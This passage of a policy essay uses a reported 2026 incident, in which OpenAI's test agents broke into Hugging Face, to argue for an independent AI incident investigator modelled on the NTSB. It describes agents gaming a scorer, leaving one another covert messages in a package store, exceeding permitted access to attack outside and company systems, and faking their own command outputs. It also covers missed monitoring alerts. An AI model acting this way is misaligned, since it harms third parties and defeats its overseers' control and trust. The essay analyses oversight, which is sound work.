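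Norway is the clearest of the three cases. Its Petroleum Directorate, founded in 1972, managed the country's oil and gas and later also supervised offshore safety. After the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, Norway tightened its rules but did not split the directorate. It created a separate Petroleum Safety Authority only in January 2004. The immediate cause was a government white paper arguing that every public inspectorate should have one clear purpose.

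The change was modest, because the directorate's safety staff already answered to a different ministry from their colleagues. Later that year gas blew out beneath the Snorre A platform. Nobody was hurt, and the new authority's investigation found serious failings by the operator. But Norway's auditor general concluded in 2019 that the authority's supervision had limited effect on how companies corrected problems. Since 2024 the body has been called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, and its work includes offshore wind and carbon storage.

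### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest the AI industry has come to a focusing event was in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked it among the most consequential shocks in AI's history. No one was injured, so as an accident it resembles Davis-Besse in 1977 more than Three Mile Island.

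OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test whether its models could write working attacks on flawed software. Each agent, a running copy of a model, was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, which led them to an internal store of software packages, one of the few services they could reach. They learned to leave one another messages there.

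The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store crashes, and staff find that someone has gained administrator control | Staff take the store offline, revoke credentials, block the known route and resume cyber tests on 7 July |
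| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face |

The first alert in the table came two weeks before the break-in. The staff who handled it recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this. OpenAI then closed one hole in the store, and by 8 July agents were using another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted several similar missed warnings. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In terms of the earlier *d ×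 r × a* model, monitoring detected the problem, but the findings did not change the decision to carry on.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI investigated itself and hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two non-profits published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

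The non-profits' report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the more informative about the agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method, but OpenAI had not switched that check on. In many transcripts, agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

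The investigators got better access because they questioned what they were given. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The team tried to trace a random sample of messages from the agents' board to those transcripts and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of it. The company then invited the team back and supplied a set that covered more than 90 per cent. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators would have had a partial record and no way to complete it.

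The investigation had other limits. The team could not run the model chiefly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts too long for people. One of the AI assistants used for this summarised an agent's dishonest and malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was either. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had faked the output of their own commands, a kind of falsification that aircraft accident investigators don't usually have to look for in flight recorder data.

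The agreed scope ended on 13 July. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press, a writer from the consumer group Public Citizen asked what happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI discovering it. The main account of those days comes from OpenAI.

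The NTSB works on different terms:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by invitation | The board, under a duty set by Congress |
| Who sets the questions | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | The board |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply, and interviews with nine researchers | Subpoenas, and a duty on operators to preserve wreckage and records |
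| The company's part | Host, source of data and editor of non-public details | Supplies experts who work under the board's direction |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms | The board publishes its findings and a file of evidence |
| Time | Six days on site, published four weeks after the agreement | A preliminary report in about 30 days, a final one often in one to two years |
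| Excluded subjects | Safeguards, security damage, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies | None by agreement with the operator |

The NTSB also depends on the industry for expertise, since Boeing's engineers help investigate Boeing's crashes. That creates a conflict of interest, but the board decides what they work on and can overrule them. The METR investigation most resembles the NTSB's preliminary report. It established the basic facts quickly and described its gaps more openly than most company documents do, but there was no agreement to produce a final report explaining how training had produced the behaviour.

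### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months.

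Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony and to bring in experts such as METR. Common Dreams quotes them as writing that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". That overlooks the victim, Hugging Face, which analysed some 17,600 automated actions from its own records and had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. But a victim's records can't show why the attack began, and many incidents inside a company would have no outside victim. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet.

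Compulsory reporting would be a smaller first step. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal system for reporting AI incidents because it considers the existing catalogues, run by the OECD and a non-profit, too limited for government use. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked legislators to examine whether stronger laws are needed.

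The policy writer Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time. He proposes that the White House tell developers to admit third-party evaluators after an incident and keep some there permanently. He argues that evaluators already know the companies' staff and culture, and would remain useful whichever department ends up controlling AI policy. He concedes that they could come to serve the companies' interests and that somebody in government must oversee them. His scheme could start within weeks, but a President could decline to send evaluators to a favoured company, whereas the NTSB has a duty to investigate accidents whoever the operator is.

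The NTSB's early years also suggest keeping a new investigator out of the Department of Commerce, where it might have to criticise the department's own AI testing centre.

### Acting now or waiting

The evidence from precursors is real but thin. METR's Frontier Risk Report counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and none became a catastrophe. If each had carried a 7 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of getting through all 44 would be 0.93⁴⁴, or about 4 per cent, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1 per cent each, the chance would be about 64 per cent. The clean record therefore can't distinguish a negligible risk from one that would matter a great deal once there are hundreds of incidents a year. (The sum treats the incidents as independent and equally serious, which they were not.)

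OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. Both claims are reasons to wait before separating oversight, but OpenAI has an interest in making them, and the safeguards were absent where the danger arose.

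Rules set early can become outdated and stay in force for years. In one of its last major decisions, in January 1974, the AEC prescribed deliberately pessimistic methods for calculating whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work. This was reasonable because few tests had been done. Later research showed that the methods overstated the danger, but the NRC did not allow realistic calculations as a general alternative until 1988. A legal test for AI would probably go out of date much sooner, and it would still take up scarce safety staff's time. Leicht also fears that a hasty government might impose export controls or involve the intelligence agencies.

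These objections apply much less to an investigator, which makes no rules about how to build a model. An investigator would still need money and experts' time, and companies would worry about secrets and lawsuits. In transport, US law already partly addresses the worry about lawsuits by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. A duty to report incidents could also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old logs, and a company that expected punishment might search less. The duty would therefore work better alongside a requirement to keep logs and check them.

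Waiting also weakens political support, because alarm fades, as it did within a year of Deepwater Horizon. Those who want a law need a text ready for the next incident, and it should address what went wrong. Proposals for licensing private verifiers predate July's break-in, in which alerts reached staff who let the tests continue. An annual audit might have missed that failure, but a duty to stop a test after such an alert would have addressed it directly.

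Congress could limit the damage from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence again before renewing the rule, but after several years without a disaster, the companies might be the only ones still paying attention.
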